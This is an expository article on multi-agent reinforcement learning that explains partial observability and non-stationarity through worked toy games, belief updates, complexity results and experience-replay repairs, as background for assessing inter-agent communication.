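# Partial observability and non-stationarity in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the case for communication

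## Reinforcement learning with one learner and with several

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes its behaviour to earn higher rewards later. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in the same world, so the reward one agent gets for an action depends on what the others do at the same time. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) lists autonomous driving, sensor networks, robotics and game playing among the applications of multi-agent reinforcement learning.

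Two recurring problems in multi-agent reinforcement learning are partial observability, meaning that each agent sees only part of the world, and non-stationarity, meaning that an agent's partners are also learning, so what it has learned about them goes out of date. A common proposal is to let the agents send each other messages. Judging that proposal requires exact definitions, which begin with a single learner because most multi-agent methods are single-agent methods with additions.

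### One learner

The standard model of one agent in a world is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A state s is a full description of the world at one moment, enough to predict what follows from the agent's actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r. The process then repeats from s′.

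A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The measure of its success is the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. Most environments involve chance, so the agent tries to maximize the expected return. The value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q* is this function for the best possible policy. An agent with a table of Q* needs no further planning, because the best action in any state is the one with the highest entry.

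Q-learning fills in that table from experience alone, without first working out the transition probabilities. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the gap between a fresh estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state) and the old entry. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap the agent closes. For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor, one step from a door with a parcel behind it. Its entry for "go forward" in the corridor is 0.2, and its entry for "open" at the door is already 1. The robot goes forward to the door and receives no reward for that step. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the fresh estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the gap is 0.7, and the new entry is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. On the next pass it becomes 0.725, as the value of the parcel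 spreads back from the door to the corridor.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of using a table, making actions more probable when high returns followed them. Actor-critic methods combine the two ideas by training a policy (the actor) in this way, with a learned value estimate (the critic) providing the feedback on its actions.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also shrink, but not too fast, so that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. A constant α of 0.5, as in the example, does not qualify. The proof also requires the values to be stored in a table, so it does not cover a neural network that approximates them.

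The model also assumes the Markov property and stationarity. The Markov property means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history adds no information about what happens next. Stationarity means that the transition probabilities and the reward function stay the same over time, so an action in a given state has the same distribution of outcomes on every try. Watkins and Dayan assume both when they let the average reward depend only on the state and the action and let the state change by a fixed law. The guarantee needs these conditions because each table entry is a kind of running average over past tries, and if the distribution of outcomes changes while the agent is averaging, the entry has no fixed value to converge to.

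A single agent that sees only part of the state can recover the Markov property by treating its whole history h of actions and observations as the state and applying the same update to Q(h, a) (Amato, 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). The drawback is the size of the table, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

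### Several learners

A Markov decision process can represent other agents only as part of the environment. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this view solipsistic because it treats the other agents' behaviour as fixed, and proposed the Markov game (also called a stochastic game) instead. A Markov game has one set of states, but each agent has its own set of actions and its own reward function. Transitions and rewards depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all agents' actions at one step. A Markov game with a single agent is a Markov decision process.

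Littman also warned that training two Q-learners against each other has no mathematical justification, but tested it in a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. After a million steps, one of the resulting policies won 99.5 per cent of its games against a random mover and 76.3 per cent against a hand-built player, but none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. A Q-learner trained against a fixed random opponent also won none against its own challenger, so the presence of a second learner cannot be the whole explanation. Littman attributed the failure largely to Q-learning's deterministic policies, which a well-prepared defender can always block in this game. The lack of a mathematical guarantee therefore does not settle how well such learners perform in practice.

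The case for communication mostly concerns teams, which are sets of agents that share one reward. As Huh and Mohapatra (2023) point out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a shared reward is often the natural choice because it can be hard to write a separate reward for each agent and trivial to write one for the group. Two tiny team games are enough to test most of the claims about messages by hand.

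In the door game, a parcel is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and only robot A sees which. The team earns a reward of 1 if both robots open the door with the parcel, and 0 otherwise.

In the matching game, each door holds a parcel, and both robots know this. The team earns 1 if the robots open the same door and 0 otherwise.

In both games the robots choose at the same moment, so neither can see the other's choice first. Robot B in the door game lacks a fact about the world, whereas the only thing a robot doesn't know in the matching game is which door its partner will pick.

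The Markov game has to change in one respect to describe the door game, since its agents see the whole state. The standard model of a team whose members each see part of the state is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato gives it nine components:

| Component | Meaning | In the door game |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of agents | robots A and B |
| S | the set of states, with the probability of starting in each | parcel left or parcel right, ½ each |
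| Aᵢ | the actions available to agent i | open left, open right |
| T | transition probabilities: the chance of each next state, given the state and the joint action | nothing to specify, as the game ends after one step |
| R | the team's reward, given the state and the joint action | 1 if both robots open the parcel's door, otherwise 0 |
| Oᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | "left" or "right" for A, a single blank for B |
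| O | observation probabilities: the chance of each combination of observations | A's observation always matches the parcel's place, B's is always blank |
| H | the horizon, or number of steps | 1 |
| γ | the discount factor | 1 |

In Amato's basic version, agents receive observations only after they act. The door game requires the common variant in which the starting state also produces an observation, so that robot A can look before it acts. The matching game fits the same scheme, with a single state and a blank observation for each robot.

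An agent's local observation is what it perceives at one step. Its local policy maps its own history of actions and observations to an action, and a joint policy consists of one local policy per agent. In the door game, "A opens the door where it sees the parcel, B always opens left" is a joint policy that earns 1 whenever the parcel is on the left. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected return, which is in general far harder than solving a Markov decision process.

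### Who learns from what

The model specifies what the agents can observe when they act, but not what information the learning algorithm can use to improve them during training. Amato sorts the field into three arrangements based on this training information.

A central controller collects every agent's history and picks the joint action. This makes the team one large agent, so any single-agent method applies, with joint histories and joint actions replacing individual ones. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, controls all its units this way. In the door game, a central controller would easily learn to order both robots to open the left door when robot A reports "left". But the reports and orders need a channel that is fast, free and reliable at every step of execution. The controller also scales poorly. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement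 Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) notes that the input to a central network grows in proportion to the number of agents, while its output, which has to cover every joint action, grows exponentially.

Independent learning needs no communication channel. Each agent runs a single-agent method such as Q-learning on its own observations, its own actions and the shared reward, treating the other agents as part of the world. It is one of the few options when agents must learn while deployed, with no simulator or separate training phase. Its weakness is that the reward depends on the joint action, but each agent's table lists only its own actions. In the matching game, if each robot is still opening the two doors equally often, both robots' tables show ½ for left and ½ for right. A joint table would show 1 for the two matching pairs and 0 for the others, but the robots have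 only their separate tables, which favour neither door. Amato notes that, more generally, when several joint policies are equally good, agents may fail to coordinate even if their individual values have converged, because each may pick its part of a different joint policy.

In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), the learning algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions, and even the true state, during training, which usually takes place in a simulator. A common device is a centralised critic, a value estimate that takes all of these as input. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato calls CTDE methods the most common, notes that nobody has formally defined the category, and includes in it any method that uses information or coordination during learning that is unavailable during execution.

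This is all the help the robots need in the matching game. Training can settle on the left door, and the robots then match every time without communicating. In the door game, however, training ends before anyone has placed today's parcel. Pooled information may teach robot B everything about how the game works and how robot A behaves, but B still won't know which of the two closed doors to open.

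### Four difficulties and one proposed remedy

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) names four main difficulties of learning in a group, whose labels vary slightly across the literature.

- Partial observability is the condition in which an agent's local observation does not determine the state.
- Non-stationarity is the change over training in the rewards and transitions that one agent experiences, caused by the other agents' learning.
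- Dimension explosion is the growth in the number of joint actions as agents join with choices of their own, so that N agents with ten actions each have 10ᴺ combinations between them.
- Credit assignment is the problem of working out whose action earned a shared reward, as when one agent walks away from a resource just as its partner collects another, and the team's reward reinforces the mistake.

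Communication is meant to help with partial observability and non-stationarity, and sometimes with other problems. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adds exponentially growing action spaces to the list. *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective* (2025) opens as research papers typically do, by naming partial observability and non-stationarity and then offering communication as "a promising solution to these challenges", on the ground that shared information gives agents a fuller understanding of their surroundings. Zhu and colleagues write that agents can share observations, intentions or experience to stabilise learning.

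These statements blur a distinction that Maisonhaute and colleagues make. In their account, sharing observations helps with partial observability because the receiver learns more about the state. Sharing intentions, or estimates of how good the available actions are, helps with non-stationarity because the receiver can better predict what the sender will do. In the door game, robot B needs exactly what robot A observes, whereas in the matching game no observation is worth sending, and a useful message would have to announce a choice of door.

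The introductions make the broad claim, examined here, that agents reduce both partial observability and non-stationarity by sharing their local information.

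## Partial observability

Partial observability is a property of a Dec-POMDP's observation function O. This function gives the probability O(o₁, …, oₙ | a, s′) that agents 1, …, n receive observations o₁, …, oₙ respectively after the joint action a leads to state s′.

Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, attribute partial observability to noisy and limited sensors. A noisy sensor sometimes gives a wrong reading. A limited sensor gives the same reading in different states, like a laser range-finder that cannot detect an object outside its field of view. Either defect is harmful when states that can produce the same reading require different actions.

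### One agent: histories and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process with an observation function added. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates it with a corridor of four squares, numbered here from west to east, with the goal at square 3. The agent can tell when it is on the goal, but squares 1, 2 and 4 look identical to it. It can move east or west. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. If the agent walks into the end of the corridor, it stays where it is.

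The simplest policy maps the latest observation to an action, so the agent must do the same thing in squares 1, 2 and 4, although the goal is east of squares 1 and 2 and west of square 4. An agent that always goes east and starts in square 4 can reach the goal only when a move fails, which takes ten steps on average. Averaged over the three possible starting squares, always going east takes about 4.5 steps, and choosing at random takes 4. Repeating the cycle east, east, west takes only about 2.35, but the agent has to remember where it is in the cycle.

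The systematic way to use the past is a belief state, which is a probability distribution over states. After action a and observation o, the agent turns its old belief b into a new one, b′, by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability that the action led to state s′. Multiplying by O(o | s′, a) gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

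Suppose the agent in the corridor starts with probability ⅓ on each of squares 1, 2 and 4, and goes east. It is in square 2 only if it started in square 1 and the move worked, which has probability ⅓ × 0.9 = 0.3. It is in square 4 if it started there and walked into the wall, which also has probability 0.3. It is in square 1 if it started in square 1 or 2 and the move failed, which has probability 2 × ⅓ × 0.1 = 0.067. The remaining 0.333 is the probability that it is on the goal. If the agent sees that it is not on the goal, it sets that probability to 0 and divides the other three by their sum, 0.667.

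| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before moving | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After going east, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After seeing that this is not the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After going east again without finding the goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

After two unsuccessful moves east, the agent is probably at the eastern end. Going west now reaches the goal with probability 0.9 × 0.736 + 0.1 × 0.164 = 0.68, and going east with probability 0.22. Its latest observation is the same as before, so only its history gives it a reason to turn round.

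Kaelbling and colleagues note that a properly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that earlier actions and observations add no further information about the current state. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation, so beliefs have the Markov property even though observations do not. The agent can therefore treat its belief as the state of an ordinary Markov decision process.

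A full history also restores the Markov property, but it grows with every step, while a belief always has one number per state. However, an agent can compute its belief only if it knows T and O. Learning agents usually don't know them, so they tend to work from histories, often compressed by a recurrent neural network.

### Several agents: no shared belief

In the decentralised tiger problem, a standard test case that Oliehoek and colleagues describe, two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, and the two arrangements are equally likely. At each step, an agent can open a door or listen. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other agent.

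Suppose both agents listen once and agent 1 hears the tiger on the left. Its belief that the tiger is on the left is now 0.85. A lone agent could plan with that belief alone. In the team version, opening the correct door together earns a higher reward than opening it alone, and a joint mistake brings a smaller penalty than a mistake by one agent, so agent 1 also needs to know what agent 2 is about to do. That depends on what agent 2 heard. The probability that it heard the same thing is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, since the agents agree if both are right or both are wrong. To predict agent 2's action, agent 1 also needs to know its policy, for example how many consistent noises agent 2 requires before it opens a door. The number of noise sequences that agent 2 may have heard doubles each time they listen.

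If agent 2's policy is fixed and agent 1 knows it, agent 1 faces a single-agent problem in which agent 2's history is an additional hidden part of the state. But the best policy for agent 2 depends in turn on agent 1's, and if each agent explicitly models the other, the result is an infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs. Dec-POMDP planning avoids the regress by computing all the policies together before the agents act. During execution, each agent knows the joint policy and its own history, but not the other agents' histories.

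This leaves the team without a single belief to act on, which is what made the corridor manageable. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that no agent has the information during execution to compute a joint belief, meaning the distribution over states given everyone's actions and observations. The agents have no common signal on which to base their choices. In the door game, robot A's belief puts probability 1 on the correct side and robot B's puts ½ on each. Robot A knows the best joint action but can carry out only its own half of it.

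Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) write in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that a single agent with a partial view of the state has to remember, while an agent in a team also has to predict its teammates' behaviour. The model requires this in general, but they found that agents with no observations at all still score respectably on some benchmarks.

### Four kinds of observability

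Teams differ in how much their members collectively know. Pynadath and Tambe define four cases in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002). The examples below adapt a problem from Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004). In that problem, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible, but their moves sometimes fail.

| Kind | What the observations determine | Example |
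|---|---|---|
| Individual observability | Each agent's own observation determines the state | Each robot sees both robots' positions |
| Collective observability | All observations put together determine the state | Each robot sees only its own position |
| Collective partial observability | The general case: even put together, the observations may leave the state open | Each robot sees its own position, but the terrain affects their moves and neither can sense it |
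| Non-observability | Nothing, because every agent always receives the same blank observation | Both robots have lost their sensors |

Every individually observable task is also collectively observable, and both kinds are special cases of collective partial observability, which places no condition on the observations. In the tiger problem, even the agents' pooled observations don't determine the state. If both agents hear the tiger on the left, their pooled belief that it is there is 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. If they hear it on different sides, which happens about a quarter of the time, their pooled belief returns to ½.

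A game can be collectively observable even when some agents have more information about the state than others. The door game meets the definition because robot A's observation alone determines the state, even though robot B knows nothing about the parcel. The matching game has only one state, so even a blank observation determines it, which makes the game individually observable.

In the grid problem, unlike most collectively observable tasks, neither robot's movements or readings affect the other's. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that in such cases each robot can act optimally using only its current position and the time, without remembering how it got there. Each robot still doesn't know where its partner is, so it is certain of only its own part of the state, which is a much weaker condition than being certain of the whole state.

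### The door game without messages

The door game is small enough to calculate exactly how much reward the team loses to partial observability. Robot A has four deterministic policies, because it can assign either door to each of its two observations. Robot B always receives the same blank observation, so it has only two. The table lists the team's average reward for all eight pairs.

| Robot A's policy | B always opens left | B always opens right |
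|---|---|---|
| Open the door with the parcel | ½ | ½ |
| Always open left | ½ | 0 |
| Always open right | 0 | ½ |
| Open the door without the parcel | 0 | 0 |

No pair earns more than ½. Randomising doesn't help either. If B opens left with probability p, it does so wherever the parcel is, so it finds the parcel with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, and the team earns nothing when B is wrong. If both robots base their choices on a coin tossed together beforehand, their expected reward is an average of entries in the table, so it can't exceed ½ either. Oliehoek and colleagues prove more generally that every Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon has a deterministic optimal joint policy.

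A central controller with access to A's observation earns 1, so the team loses half of its possible reward by acting separately. A's sight does not raise the team's reward in this game. If A were as blind as B, the game would be non-observable, and the robots could still earn ½ by both opening the left door every time. Memory cannot help B if the game is repeated and the parcel is placed anew each round, because all of B's past observations are blank.

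### How hard it is to plan

Larger tasks have too many policies to list, and complexity theory describes how quickly the computation grows with the size of the task. It deals with yes-or-no questions, so the question here is whether some joint policy earns an expected total reward of at least K within a given number of steps. Unlike a learning agent, the planner knows the full model, including T, O and the reward function.

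The theory sorts such questions into classes according to the resources they need as the description of the problem gets longer:

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description.
- NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take longer.
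- PSPACE contains those that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs.
- EXP contains those that a computer can answer in exponential time.
- NEXP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long.

Each class contains the ones listed before it. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

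| Planning problem, finite horizon | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state (Markov decision process) | P-complete |
| One agent with partial observations (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with partial observations (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the single-agent results in 1987. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved the result for teams in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000), assuming that the horizon is shorter than the number of states. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can answer the question in every case, even for a single agent with partial observations.

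Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ, so a polynomial-time algorithm for all POMDPs remains conceivable. No such algorithm can exist for all Dec-POMDPs, because P and NEXP provably differ. If EXP and NEXP also differ, as most complexity theorists believe, the hardest Dec-POMDPs need more than exponential time.

Part of the reason is the sheer number of policies. A deterministic policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations that the agent might receive. With |A| actions, |O| observations and h steps, *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) gives the number of such policies for one agent as

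|A|^((|O|^h − 1)/(|O| − 1))

The number of deterministic policies an agent has is the number of actions raised to the number of observation sequences it could have seen. In the tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, an agent has 3 policies for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and about 14 million for four. With two agents, the number of joint policies is the square of this, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ for four steps.

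A single agent with partial observations can decide on one history at a time, because the best way to continue after a given history depends only on the belief it leads to. In a team, agent 1's best action after a given history depends on what agent 2 does after each history agent 2 might have had, and vice versa, so the planner has to choose both policies together. The gap between one agent and two comes from this dependence and not just from the number of policies, since a single agent has just as many to choose from.

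The proof by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman illustrates this dependence. It starts from a puzzle known to be NEXP-complete, the problem of deciding whether tiles of given types can fill an n × n board so that all neighbours match and a particular tile occupies the corner. The puzzle's description is short even when the board is large, because n takes few digits to write. For example, a board 1,024 squares wide has over a million squares, but its width takes only about ten binary digits to write.

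They then convert any such puzzle into a game for two agents. The game picks two squares of the board at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its own square. The team loses a point if no correct tiling contains both answers, for example if the agents name different tiles for the same square or clashing tiles for neighbouring squares, and otherwise loses nothing. Since neither agent knows which square its partner received, the team can be sure of losing nothing only if both policies contain the same complete and correct tiling. Finding out whether the team can achieve an expected reward of 0 therefore means finding out whether the puzzle has a solution.

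### Why collective observability is not enough

In the tiling game, neither agent observes how their two squares are related, which is part of the state. In the worst case, planning is no easier even when the agents' observations together determine the state, so that nothing is hidden from the team as a whole.

The conference paper of 2000 proves this for three or more agents by adding a third agent that sees the entire state but has only one action and affects nothing. The task is then collectively observable by definition, but the other two agents face the same problem as before. The paper left the two-agent case open.

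Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in the journal version of *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, with or without collective observability. In the proof, each agent receives a square and names a tile for it. Under collective observability, at least one agent must see each part of the state, so the relation between the squares cannot be hidden there while the agents choose their tiles. After naming their tiles, the agents repeat back their squares bit by bit. The environment keeps one bit of each agent's square as a check and shows it only to the other agent. An agent that misreports its square risks a penalty, because it doesn't know which bit is the check. The relation between the squares becomes part of the state only once the agents can no longer change their tiles.

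The door game has the same structure, because the team as a whole knows where the parcel is but the robot that needs this information doesn't have it. Individual observability reduces the complexity of planning for a team to P. Pynadath and Tambe show that removing all the sensors also makes planning easier, since a non-observable task is only NP-complete, but the team will usually earn less reward. Free communication can also lower the complexity, by an amount that depends on the kind of observability.

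These results describe the worst case, and particular tasks can be much easier. Goldman and Zilberstein identify classes of goal-directed problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, in which the robots do not affect each other's movements or readings. However, they cite a proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that even approximating the best joint policy remains in the NEXP range for collectively observable teams.

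## Non-stationarity

In the door game, robot B knows no more about the parcel on its thousandth attempt than on its first. But robot A's behaviour changes during training, which changes the reward B can expect for opening a given door. The cause is easiest to see in the transition probabilities and rewards as a single agent experiences them.

### The world as one agent experiences it

Suppose agent i can see the state of a Markov game. The next state depends on its own action aᵢ and on a₋ᵢ, the actions of all the other agents. An independent learner keeps no record of a₋ᵢ, so the transition probabilities it experiences are an average over everything the others might do:

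Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over all combinations of the others' actions, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability that their policies produce a given combination in state s. The reward is an average of the same kind:

Rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) R(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

T and R stay the same during training, but Tᵢ and Rᵢ change as the other agents learn and update their policies π₋ᵢ, so the same action in the same state begins to have different results. If the agents send messages, the way a sender encodes them is part of its policy, so their meaning can shift too. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the factor π₋ᵢ also appears when agents see only part of the state and act on their histories. Several other terms then depend on the other agents' policies too, which makes the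 exact correction intractable.

The door game lasts one step, so only the reward matters. The parcel is on the left with probability ½, and if it is, the team earns 1 when both agents open the left door. B's expected reward for opening left is therefore ½ times the probability that A opens left when it sees the parcel on the left. The same holds for the right door.

| Robot A's policy | Value to B of opening left | Value to B of opening right |
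|---|---|---|
| Open either door at random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Open the door with the parcel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always open left | 0.5 | 0 |

A could easily pass through all three rows. It starts by choosing at random. If B happens to open left most of the time, A earns almost nothing when the parcel is on the right, whichever door it opens, so it may end up always opening left. B then learns that the right door is worthless, which is true only until A starts to follow what it sees. B's observation is blank throughout, so it can detect the change only through the rewards.

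### What happens to the convergence guarantee

Watkins and Dayan's proof for Q-learning assumes that the average reward depends only on the state and the action, but B's average reward also depends on which row A has reached in the table.

Suppose B uses a learning rate of 1/n on its nth try of a door, which makes each table entry a plain average of past rewards. B opens left 1,000 times while A acts at random and 100 times after A has begun to follow the parcel. Its entry for left is then about (250 + 50) ÷ 1,100 = 0.27, although the door is now worth 0.5. After another 900 tries, the entry is only 0.375. It catches up slowly because the learning rate shrinks, as the theorem requires. A constant rate of 0.1 would close nine tenths of the gap in about 22 tries on average, but the entry would never stop fluctuating.

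The Markov property also fails. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) points out that the other agents' choices probably depend on the history of play, so the history influences what happens when an agent returns to a state. In the matching game, for example, the state is always the same, but whether the left door gives a reward depends on which door the partner learned to prefer in earlier rounds. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* gives formal conditions under which this happens, and relates them to whether an agent can observe the effects of the others' actions.

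### Stored experience that has gone out of date

Non-stationarity more directly harms agents that learn from stored data. In deep Q-learning, a neural network replaces the table, and the agent stores many past steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. It trains the network on random samples of these steps, a technique called experience replay. Replay lets the agent use each step many times and keeps the network from fitting only the most recent experience. When several agents learn at once, however, many of the stored steps were taken with partners whose policies have since changed.

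Earlier researchers had turned off experience replay or kept only recent experience in memory. Foerster and colleagues wanted to keep the whole memory and tried two methods for doing so.

The first uses importance weights. Alongside each step, the memory records the probability that the other agents' policies gave to the actions they took. When the agent later trains on that step, it multiplies the error by

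weight = probability of those actions under the others' present policies ÷ probability when the step was stored

For example, suppose that in the door game B has stored many tries of the left door from when A acted at random, but A now always opens the door with the parcel.

| Parcel | Door A opened | Share of stored tries | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | ¼ | 1 | 1 ÷ ½ = 2 |
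| Left | Right | ¼ | 0 | 0 ÷ ½ = 0 |
| Right | Left | ¼ | 0 | 0 ÷ ½ = 0 |
| Right | Right | ¼ | 0 | 1 ÷ ½ = 2 |

The plain average of the stored rewards is 0.25, the value of the left door with the old partner. The weighted average is ¼ × 1 × 2 = 0.5, the value with the new partner, and B gets this estimate without opening the door again.

In larger tasks, the weights can vary enormously. As the agents explore less, their policies become nearly deterministic. Most old actions are then very unlikely under these policies, and only a few stored steps still carry much weight. Foerster and colleagues reduced this variation by limiting the weights to between 0.01 and 2, which introduced some bias. Their weights were approximate because the agents saw only part of the state. The method also needs the partners' action probabilities, so the agents no longer learn from their own experience alone.

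The second repair, called a fingerprint, is much simpler. An agent's value function would be stationary if it took the other agents' policies as an input, but a neural network policy has far too many parameters for this. However, the agent only needs to represent the policies that produced the data in its memory, and these lie along a single path through training. Foerster and colleagues therefore added the training iteration and the current exploration rate (the probability of choosing a random action) to each observation.

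They tested both repairs in the strategy game StarCraft, in battles of three marines against three and five against five. Each marine was a separate agent that saw only the area around it. Fingerprints greatly improved the performance of networks without memory. Importance weights helped slightly, and combining the two brought no further gain. Recurrent networks, which have memory, gained less, and in the smaller battle neither repair helped them. A recurrent network could partly infer the stage of training, since teammates that act randomly probably come from an early episode. The researchers could predict the exploration rate from the network's internal state even when it received no fingerprint.

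Ordinary replay without any repair also did better than no replay in every case, so outdated data did less harm in these battles than having no stored data. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another repair, in which all the agents train together on experience from the same moments.

### Endless adaptation

Papoudakis and colleagues illustrate a different failure with repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one agent favours paper, the other learns to favour scissors, the first then learns to favour rock, and the cycle may continue indefinitely.

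Policies are more likely to settle in a team than in a game of pure conflict such as rock-paper-scissors. If teammates with deterministic policies change them one at a time, and only when the change raises the expected shared reward, they never return to an earlier joint policy. A finite game has finitely many deterministic joint policies, so the changes must eventually stop.

Simultaneous changes can still produce a cycle. Suppose that in the matching game A opens left and B opens right. Each robot infers from the reward of 0 that its partner chose the other door, so each switches to that door. Now A opens right and B opens left, and if both keep following this rule, they never meet. Any randomness in when they switch eventually breaks the cycle.

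Real learners explore and switch at different times, and Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, found that they do settle. They first tested the matching game with a reward of 10 instead of 1. Independent Q-learners that explored less over time coordinated quickly, and each of the two doors became the convention in about half of the trials. Learners that could see their partner's actions and kept a value for every joint action did only slightly better. They chose actions by averaging the joint values over what they expected the partner to do, which gave nearly the same values that the independent learners had found.

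Claus and Boutilier also offer a convergence theorem for a team that plays the same one-step game repeatedly. It requires that learning rates shrink as in ordinary Q-learning, that every agent try every action infinitely often, and that exploration decay to zero. Under these conditions, the probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium approaches 1. An equilibrium is a joint action that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. They argue that leaving an equilibrium takes many exploratory moves close together, which becomes ever less likely as exploration decays.

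### Settling on the wrong joint action

The theorem does not guarantee the best equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier show why with the climbing game, in which two agents each choose a, b or c and receive the reward in the corresponding cell of the payoff matrix.

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

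The best joint action is for both agents to choose a. But if agent 2 is still choosing at random, agent 1 earns (11 − 30 + 0) ÷ 3 = −6.33 on average from a, −5.67 from b and 1.67 from c. It learns to play c, and so does agent 2. Agent 1 then discovers that b earns 6 against a partner that plays c, and once agent 1 has moved to b, agent 2 finds that b earns 7. Both agents then keep playing b, because either would earn −30 by trying a alone.

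Matignon and colleagues ran this game 500 times with independent Q-learners, using the exploration settings that had worked best, and only 16 per cent of the trials ended at the optimum. In the penalty game, which has two equally good equilibria and a penalty of −100 for mixing them, 97 per cent of trials succeeded, but success depended heavily on how fast exploration faded. In a separate series of runs with the same starting level of randomness, 96.6 per cent of trials reached the optimum when randomness was reduced by 0.3 per cent per round. The success rate was 73.4 per cent with a reduction of 0.2 per cent per round, and 0 with a reduction of 10 per cent.

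In the climbing game, the agents correctly estimate that c is the best action against a partner that chooses at random. Their mistake is to use the partner's behaviour during exploration to predict what it will do once it has learned. Later papers call this failure relative overgeneralisation.

One remedy is to learn a value that does not depend on what the partners are currently doing. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, raises an action's table entry when the action earns more than before and ignores worse results. In a deterministic game, the entry approaches the highest reward the action can earn if the partners cooperate, which for agent 1 here is 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c, so the partners' learning no longer moves the target. Because several actions can tie for best, an agent changes its policy only when its current choice is no longer among the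 best. In the matching game, both robots therefore keep the first door at which they meet.

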